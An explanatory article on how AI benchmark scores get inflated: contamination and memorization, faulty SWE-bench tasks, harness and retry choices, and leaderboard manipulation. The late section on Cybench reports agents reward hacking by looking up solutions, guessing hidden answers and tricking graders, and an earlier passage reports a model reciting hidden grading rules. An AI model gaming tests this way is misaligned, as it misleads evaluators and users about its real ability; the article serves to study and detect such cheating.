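When the training data is secret, a tester can try to get the test items out of the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the probability tends to be higher for text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues measured this for the GSM8K test set. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities and divided by the number of characters, c:

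(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all the text before xᵢ)

They then compared the result with how much each model's score fell on new problems. The rank correlation was 0.36, so models that gave the test text a higher probability tended to be more overfitted, with many exceptions. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b gave the highest and lowest probabilities in the study but were overfitted to a similar degree. Math-Shepherd was among the most overfitted models, even though it gave the test text a rather low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on artificially generated solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback contained information about the correct solutions to GSM8K problems.

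Reciting a test item is better evidence of a leak than assigning it a high probability. A tester can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest, but a capable model may guess it. A missing wrong answer in a multiple-choice question is much harder to guess. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models supplied the missing option.

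Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, checked whether models would recite test questions without any part of those questions in the prompt. They tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet trained further to act as chatbots. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question. The researchers let it keep writing after it had answered, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test. They counted an item only if the question, any answer options and the correct answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

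One of the models, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, continued reproducing items from several tests in their original order. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval with the official solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one exercise. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a science test, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test completely.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item as wrong.

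| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | GSM8K reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last does not show that it is the weakest of the four models, because the adjusted score assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. This assumption cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not reproduce and 92% of those it did. If ERNIE had never seen the problems it did not reproduce, contamination added only about five points to its score. If it had seen those too, the gain could be much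 larger. Only a test on new problems would show which is true.

A model's failure to recite test items is weak evidence that it did not train on them. Qin and colleagues say that finding no matches does not rule out contamination. A match can also mislead when test items are closely related. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contains pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced very little elsewhere.

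Testers can look for similar signs in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Terminal-Bench grades agents on such tasks using rules hidden from the agent. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that the output of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 included hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of attempts, compared with none for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 still followed the old rule.

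Qin and colleagues repeated the test with one attempt per task. By an automatic judge's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers asked the newer model to list its instructions for a music task, it gave the exact ranges of four singing voices that the hidden test checked. Such ranges are partly a matter of convention, so the model could have guessed them. The difference between the two versions is more convincing than any one example, as is the model's persistence with a rule that no longer applied.

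### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its training data ended. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones, contamination is one possible reason. LiveCodeBench supports this comparison by recording the date of each programming problem.

Newer problems may be harder, however. An older model can help correct for this. Suppose a model whose training data ended in December 2025 solves 60% of the problems from 2025 and 45% of those from 2026. An older model, trained before either set was published, solves 40% and 35%. The older model's five-point drop suggests that the 2026 problems are slightly harder, which leaves about ten points of the newer model's 15-point drop unexplained. This correction is approximate, because harder problems may not affect both models equally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals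 the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check that compares benchmarks with one another to look for scores that rose suspiciously after a test came out.

The method also assumes that the model can't look up the answers during the test, but many current models search the web. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, another post on Reiter's blog, describes an experiment by Han and colleagues. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data, some models' scores on question-answering tests fell by 15%. New questions are therefore safe to use on a model with web access only while they and their answers remain offline.

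### Writing the test again

The most informative check is to write a new test of the same kind and compare scores on the two. This comparison can detect an advantage from any of the four routes, including those that leave no text behind. The difficulty is making sure the new test is no harder than the old one.

#### The rebuilt ImageNet test

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, which researchers had used for almost ten years. They collected new photographs from the same sources as the originals and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

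Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On another measure, which gives credit if the right answer is among a model's five best guesses, its drop equalled about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = gain from repeated use of the old test + difference in difficulty + random error

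Random error was only about one point either way, so it could not explain much. To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared models from different years. Later developers had more time to tune their models to the old test, so if this tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost more of their lead on the new one. Instead, their lead grew. On ImageNet the results closely followed a straight line:

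new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test would get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%, so a ten-point lead would grow to about eleven points. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The order of the models barely changed on either test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably harder. They had asked online workers to pick out the pictures that belonged to a category, and they built three new ImageNet tests from the same collection of photographs, all correctly labelled. In the first test, an average of 73% of the workers had selected each picture, and average scores were 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In the second, the figure was 85% and scores were 3.2 points lower. In the third, it was 93% and scores were 2.1 points higher.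 A slight change in how people choose the pictures can therefore move scores by about 14 points.

The original test averaged 71% on this measure, closest to the first of the three new tests. That new test was still much harder for the models, so something else must also make a picture difficult. The experiment also could not detect a gain from overuse of the original test if the gain was the same for every model. But it does rule out the idea that most of ten years' progress on ImageNet came from tuning to one set of pictures.

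#### GSM1k and grade-school arithmetic

Five years later, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, did the same for language models. They paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. The first draft had 2,108 problems. Reviewers checked the wording and the answers, and a second group solved each problem without seeing the intended solution. The researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. They also matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. The final test, called GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

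Zhang and colleagues checked the difficulty in more ways than the ImageNet researchers had:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was probably no harder.
- Two old models whose training data came from before GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

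The researchers tested models between April and July 2024. Scores were up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. Random error in the difference between two tests of this size is nearly two points, so a small drop for one model means little. A drop across a whole family is stronger evidence.

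Overfitted models could still solve new problems, though their old scores overstated how well. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems than on the old test but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Leading models may have done well because their developers removed test items more carefully, or because the models could do the arithmetic without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A fresh test therefore measures how much contamination raised the score, so it can show no gap even when the training data contained the whole test.

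#### Tests on current models

The closest recent equivalent is MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and changed each task's requirements or starting code. One change required file names to be in lower case. Qin and colleagues ran two agents on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead.

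These drops are larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found, but harder to interpret because a changed task may also be more difficult. Comparing the two scores doesn't separate that effect from overfitting. The result suggests that buyers should not expect DeepSWE scores to carry over exactly to similar work.

A test in a different field provides weaker evidence. In July 2026 LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reported that Kimi K3 matched the strongest models on coding tests but was only about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on biology tests. The model also kept referring to a "grader", even when a task had none. Its developers may have concentrated on tasks with automatic grading, but a model can also be better at programming than biology for ordinary reasons.

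### SWE-bench Verified: leaked solutions and faulty tasks

The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the project's code, and hidden tests check that its fix works and that nothing else has broken. Most of these tests come from the programmers who originally solved the problem, so passing them sometimes requires details that are not in the report.

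OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original, which suggests that faulty tasks had been holding scores down. OpenAI also warned that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks, because they came from public projects.

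OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, despite the earlier screening:

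- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One expected a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem report did not contain.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something that the report had not asked for. In one case the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, but the report described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

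These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Faulty tasks would lower every model's score if no solutions had leaked. When solutions have leaked, these tasks favour models that remember them, because those models may know a required function name without being told. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks, worth about six points, that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only". In its written reasoning, the model recalled when the Django project had introduced this setting.

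To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the official solutions and up to 15 turns to draw out details of each task. In the cases with the strongest evidence, a second automatic judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Gemini wrote a fix with the correct line numbers after being given only the task's ID.

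These examples show that some solutions had leaked into all three models. OpenAI went further, saying that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. That may well be true, but the examples don't show how many points each model gained from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive, because a contaminated test can make competitors look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, which makes its evidence more credible.

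#### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some leaked material in this test too, but less of it, and none of the models could reproduce a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that by April 2026 OpenAI was attaching a warning about memorisation to its own SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic included a similar note with Claude Opus 4.7.

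OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are faulty. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which software engineers and AI agents then reviewed separately. The engineers found 249 of them faulty, and the agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

The best score on this test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task would score only about 70%, so the leader must also have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. It may have memorized their solutions, but some of the faulty tasks also had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. This time, OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of the quality of its tasks.

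Several newer tests are candidates to replace the SWE-bench family. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists DeepSWE, ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs, and ITBench-AA, which covers faults in computer systems. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes another, which also judges the quality of the code. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch, covering 91 software projects, and *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* calls the test "contamination free". That was fair when the test launched in May 2026, but it becomes less certain as people use and discuss the test, and the MaxxBench results suggest that agents may already be overfitted to it.

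### How many tests a developer must train on to reach first place

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tests, so a leak in one may not change the overall ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It treats the combined ranking as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a test is then like bribing a voter to move one model to the top of its list and leave the others in the same order.

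The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. The simplest rule is to take the average. The best strategy is then to train on the tests where the model has the most to gain, until the gains make up the difference. If there are m tests, and the model's average is Δ points below the leader's, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

where G₁ is the largest possible gain on any one test, G₂ the next largest, and so on. Suppose a model is three points behind on a benchmark with 57 subjects. It needs 57 × 3 = 171 extra points in total. If it scores 60% in its weakest subjects, training on the answers could add 40 points in each, so five subjects would be enough.

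The researchers compared this with three other rules. The first ranks models by their median score. The second, pairwise majority, gives first place to a model that equals or beats each rival on at least half of the tests. The third, mean win rate, averages the share of the models that a model equals or beats on each test.

Gordienko and colleagues applied the rules to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table shows how many tests a developer would need to train on for the median model.

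| Rule for combining scores | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a model that already beats most of its rivals on a test has little more to gain from that test, so the developer must train on many tests. With an average, raising one very poor score to 100% can make up for small deficits elsewhere.

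The median model is some way behind the leader, so these figures make manipulation look harder than it is for a close competitor. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%), including the leader, could reach first place under the average rule with five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the leader could (5%).

The researchers also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

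The calculations assume that training on a test raises its score to 100% and doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. Real contamination often adds much less, so a developer might need to train on more tests than the table shows. A drawback of mean win rate is that adding or removing other models can change the order of the leaders. Stanford's HELM leaderboard originally used mean win rate, but a newer version switched to average scores in 2025, partly for this reason. A leaderboard could publish both rankings, and readers could be suspicious of a model that ranks first by average score but much lower by win rate.

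### Whether rankings survive contamination

Some critics think contamination makes rankings meaningless. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that testers can rarely rule it out, so a high score is weak evidence of ability. Reiter's post recommends measuring how models affect real users instead. Others, including Hardt, point to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where scores fell on new images but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

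Both sides have good evidence, because contamination changes the order only if it inflates some scores more than others. Suppose model A does better than model B on fresh items. A will also rank higher on the old test as long as

A's lead on fresh items > B's inflation − A's inflation

where inflation is the difference between a model's scores on the old test and on equally difficult fresh items.

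On ImageNet, the drops were all between 11 and 14 points, so the gap between any two models could change by at most about three points. On GSM8K, the drops ranged from zero to 8%, which could reorder two models a few points apart but not two that were 20 points apart. The two agents tested on MaxxBench lost 13.3 and 15.8 points, which cut Kimi's lead from 8.0 points to 5.5.

An experiment in *CoEval* shows that a ranking can put a weaker model first when only that model has seen the test. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 science questions. It then answered all of them correctly, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o mini got 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the seven-point gap between the models, but not the small model's 26-point drop.

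Contamination can be this uneven among language models because their developers, unlike the ImageNet contestants, do not share a training set. Two of the four base models in Qin and colleagues' study reproduced most of HumanEval, while the other two reproduced less than a tenth of it. The critics are therefore right about close contests on old public tests, including most contests for first place, but the defenders are right about large gaps and about models with similar training data.

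Readers who have no fresh test can use the largest drop on GSM1k, about eight points, as a rough guide. A smaller lead on an old public benchmark may come entirely from contamination. A lead of 20 points is probably real, unless only one of the developers trained on the answers.

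## Checking how the score was produced

Even on a test that no model has seen, the same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one piece of software around it and 99.9% with another. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know how each developer ran the test and whether anyone checked that the model had done the tasks.

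### What can change a score

A benchmark for agents measures a model together with its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, retries and software around it. The harness determines what the model can do at each step, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and when it has to stop. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

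Some of these choices look minor, and the footnotes to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* list several. OpenAI added a short instruction about clean code to the prompt for one programming test and removed a six-hour time limit from a hacking test. On another hacking test, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% when the harness stopped it after 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits.

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it acts. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score across levels of reasoning effort, so luck raises that score slightly, as it does in selective submission.

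**Several tries.** Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time. It fails 60% of the time, and if its tries are independent, it fails three in a row 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. If any one success counts, its score is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

or about 78%, although the model is no better than before. Whether this is a fair score depends on the use. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can run the model three times and discard the failures, but someone asking for legal advice usually can't tell which of three answers is right.

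The gain from extra tries is often smaller on a real benchmark. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one try and 68.7% within four. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every try, it would have solved 96% within four. Presumably it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Astra scored 88.0% in one try and 99.2% within four, so comparing its four-try score with Sol's single-try score would show a 43-point lead, when the lead on single-try scores is 32 points.

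A tester can also collect several answers and submit the most common one, without needing a way to check them. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, at least two of three independent answers will be right 78% of the time. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports single-attempt scores without majority voting, averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks. Averaging reduces the effect of luck without raising the expected score.

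**Excluded tasks.** A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%. If the tester drops 10 of the failed tasks as faulty, the score rises to 67%. Even if those tasks are faulty, comparing the score with other models' scores is fair only if the tester drops the same tasks for every model.

### Comparing the September 2026 releases

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the first days of September 2026, and Marie compared their published scores on the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest, 75.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (74.1%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (73.7%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (67.4%). The scores came from separate tests under partly undisclosed conditions, so they don't form a single ranking. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that Meta's result was not yet on DeepSWE's public leaderboard on 4 September.

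The companies also published scores for one another's older models, and some of these differ widely. The table combines Marie's figures for Anthropic with those in OpenAI's announcement and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench (office workflows) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
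| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |

On AutomationBench, Meta gives its own Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 49.6%, and OpenAI gives Astra 41.4%. These scores don't show that Meta's model is better, because the two companies cannot have run the test in the same way. Opus 5 scores slightly above Muse Spark in Meta's table but far below Astra in OpenAI's. The DeepSWE figures for Opus 5 and Sol, by contrast, differ by only 0.3 points between the two tables.

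OpenAI partly explains the OSWorld difference in a footnote. Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading, while OpenAI used scores from the official settings, on a subset of tasks that work without the internet.

Developers often copy their competitors' scores instead of running the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that Anthropic generally takes these scores from other developers' publications or public leaderboards. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if the procedure is the same, but he objects that a developer may tune the harness carefully for its new model and compare the result with a competitor's older score from a less favourable setup. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, describes one safeguard. Meta compared competitors' own figures with its reruns and generally published whichever was higher. This is generous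 to competitors, but it can still mix different procedures in one table.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The 62.7% and 99.9% come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models with a deliberately simple standard harness. OpenAI's table showed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but only Astra's score came from OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote and said that the harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark.

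OpenAI had explained the two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

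ARC Prize tested Astra with the standard harness and with OpenAI's settings, on games that it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with the standard harness, at the highest reasoning effort, for about $26,000. With OpenAI's settings, the best result was 99.9% for about $19,000. Astra scored 96.7% with those settings even when reasoning effort was set to "none", so the choice of harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned.

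TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% in a like-for-like comparison. Astra still leads by 55 points, so its improvement does not depend on the choice of harness, though OpenAI's table made it look much larger. The comparison with Opus 5 is less certain. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own harness. Anyone can practise on the public games, so this result needs an independent rerun, but it suggests that much of Astra's lead over Opus 5 could also come from the harness.

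OpenAI argues that its settings match the way its products work, and that a harness without them puts its models at an artificial disadvantage. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all companies' models under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, but the same conditions can favour some models over others. Meta, for example, trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding harness, according to a statement Willison quotes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. A buyer who will use a model in its developer's harness should look at the score from that harness, while someone comparing models for use in other software will learn more from a common harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each one.

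Some of OpenAI's other figures changed after publication. According to TNW, a Fortune investigation found five altered scores in archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise one. The revisions alone do not show that OpenAI was selecting favourable results, since some raised competitors' scores.

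### When a second model answers some of the questions

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 with filters that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. A customer can have a less capable Claude model answer those requests instead. A tester then has to decide whether the second model's answers belong in Fable's score.

Evaluators had already disagreed about this with the previous version, Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted the second model's answers and ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index. Vals AI, another tester, published scores both with and without those answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when they were included, and 94th with 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

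The case for a combined score is that customers pay for the whole service and get its answers, whichever model writes them. Critics object that a leaderboard of models should not credit one model with another's work. But a strict score treats a refusal as if the model lacked the ability. Testing the model without the filters would measure that ability better, but most customers can't buy the unfiltered version. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, which would change the service's score even if the model stayed the same.

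In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the choice had the largest effect on SRE-Bench, where a second model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The combined score was 22.90%, or 60 tasks. Counting the assisted tasks as failures reduced it to 10.69%, or 28 tasks. Fable handled the other 67 tasks alone, so its success rate on those was about 42%. All three figures are correct, but the 42% doesn't measure how Fable would do on the tasks that triggered the filters, which may have been harder.

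In its September table, OpenAI handled Anthropic's filtered models in three ways. On a health benchmark, it had Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. On a hacking benchmark, it used scores from a less restricted version called Mythos. It left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. OpenAI disclosed all of this in footnotes, which a reader looking only at the table would miss.

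### Passing a task without solving it

An agent can pass a task without solving it by reward hacking, such as tricking the program that checks its work, or by finding the answer somewhere. Both count as successes in the pass rate unless someone reads the transcript, the full record of the run.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks. The agents could search the web, where solutions to many old competition problems are available.

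Each model attempted each task three times: once with no rule against cheating, once with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure. There were 1,518 runs in total. A language model read every transcript, and a program searched for signs of cheating that the language model had missed. The language model then reconsidered the disagreements, and a person resolved those that remained. The researchers discarded 23 runs because one model had stopped working on the tasks.

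| Instruction | Runs | Pass rate | Solve rate (passes with no sign of cheating) | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 506 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Rule against cheating | 483 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| List of forbidden actions and warning | 506 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Without a rule, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The share of passes that involved cheating varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 19 and solved 15 without cheating.

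The solve rate of 26.1% probably underestimates what the models could do, because it counts a cheated pass as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. With no rule against cheating, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 11 of them by cheating. When told not to cheat, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Across all models, the solve rate rose to about 35% when the prompt forbade cheating, so the original pass rate may have overstated the models' ability by about six points, rather than the 15 calculated from the first row.

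"Cheating" is also a strong word for the runs in which nobody had told the models not to look for solutions. The researchers counted any pass in which the model had searched for the particular challenge, whether or not the search helped. They ran each combination only once, and estimate that a model's result could vary by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. The fall from 78 cheated passes to 11 is much too large to be chance, but small differences between individual models mean little.

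### Why NIST found only 0.3%

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published a much lower figure in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman reported that cheating had led to a successful solution in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from its private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. They described both figures as lower bounds.

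Much of the gap from Dreadnode's 37.1% comes from what each percentage is a share of. Dreadnode divided the cheated passes by all passes, while NIST divided them by all runs, including failures. On NIST's basis, Dreadnode's result is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%. That is still about 50 times higher, for several likely reasons:

- **Older models.** NIST searched logs that it had collected earlier for other purposes. Many came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI found successful searches for solutions only by o3 and GPT-5, the more recent and capable agents among those it tested.
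- **Easier searching.** Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated web search tools. NIST's agents had to reach the internet through general programming tools.
- **A stricter count.** NIST counted a case only if the cheating had produced the solution and a person had confirmed it. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the centre explains that several AI reviewers scored each transcript, and that it reported only cases with an average confidence of at least five out of ten. It may have missed some.

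Kouremetis and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This probably doesn't explain NIST's figure, because the centre later acknowledged that its Cybench prompt had not forbidden agents from looking up solutions.

NIST also found that failed attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model it examined tried to guess the hidden text on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar result from the UK, where all five models tested on hacking tasks tried to get around the rules. The tendency seems widespread among current models, but how much it inflates a score depends on the test. An agent with no internet access, for instance, can't look up a solution.

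### When cheating by a model becomes gaming by its developer

If a developer checked the transcripts properly and missed a few cases of cheating, the score contains an ordinary measurement error. The developer is gaming the test if it knows that cheating raised the score and does not disclose this. It is also gaming the test if it publishes a score from a test with obvious shortcuts without checking the transcripts, even if it did not know about the cheating, because it had good reason to check.

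Kouremetis and colleagues looked for such checks in the technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, evaluate hacking ability, but none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. For Opus 4.7, it removed cheated runs from its programming scores but reported no similar check for hacking. The companies may have run checks they did not report, or blocked the shortcuts in advance, so this is evidence of poor reporting and does not prove that the scores were inflated.

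Checking takes much less work now that AI reviewers can read the transcripts and pass doubtful cases to people. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends clear rules in the prompt and limits on internet access. The centre now runs its programming tests offline, and in its hacking tests it allows only software installation and access to approved websites. It encourages evaluators to publish transcripts where they can. SWE-bench transcripts were already public when a loophole was discovered, so outsiders could go back and measure its effect.

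### The minimum a score report should contain

Some developers already publish much of the necessary detail. Meta's evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 has appendices on test configurations, sample sizes and error margins. A short table next to the score would be enough for most readers, if it gave the following:

1. **The model.** The exact version, its reasoning effort, and the share of tasks on which another model helped, with scores both including and excluding them.
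2. **The test.** The benchmark's version, the number of tasks, and any tasks that the developer changed or left out, with the reason.
3. **The harness.** The prompt, tools, internet access, and limits on time and turns, with any differences between the models in the comparison.
4. **The tries.** How many times the model attempted each task and how the developer turned the attempts into one score, along with the number of versions and settings it tested before choosing this result.
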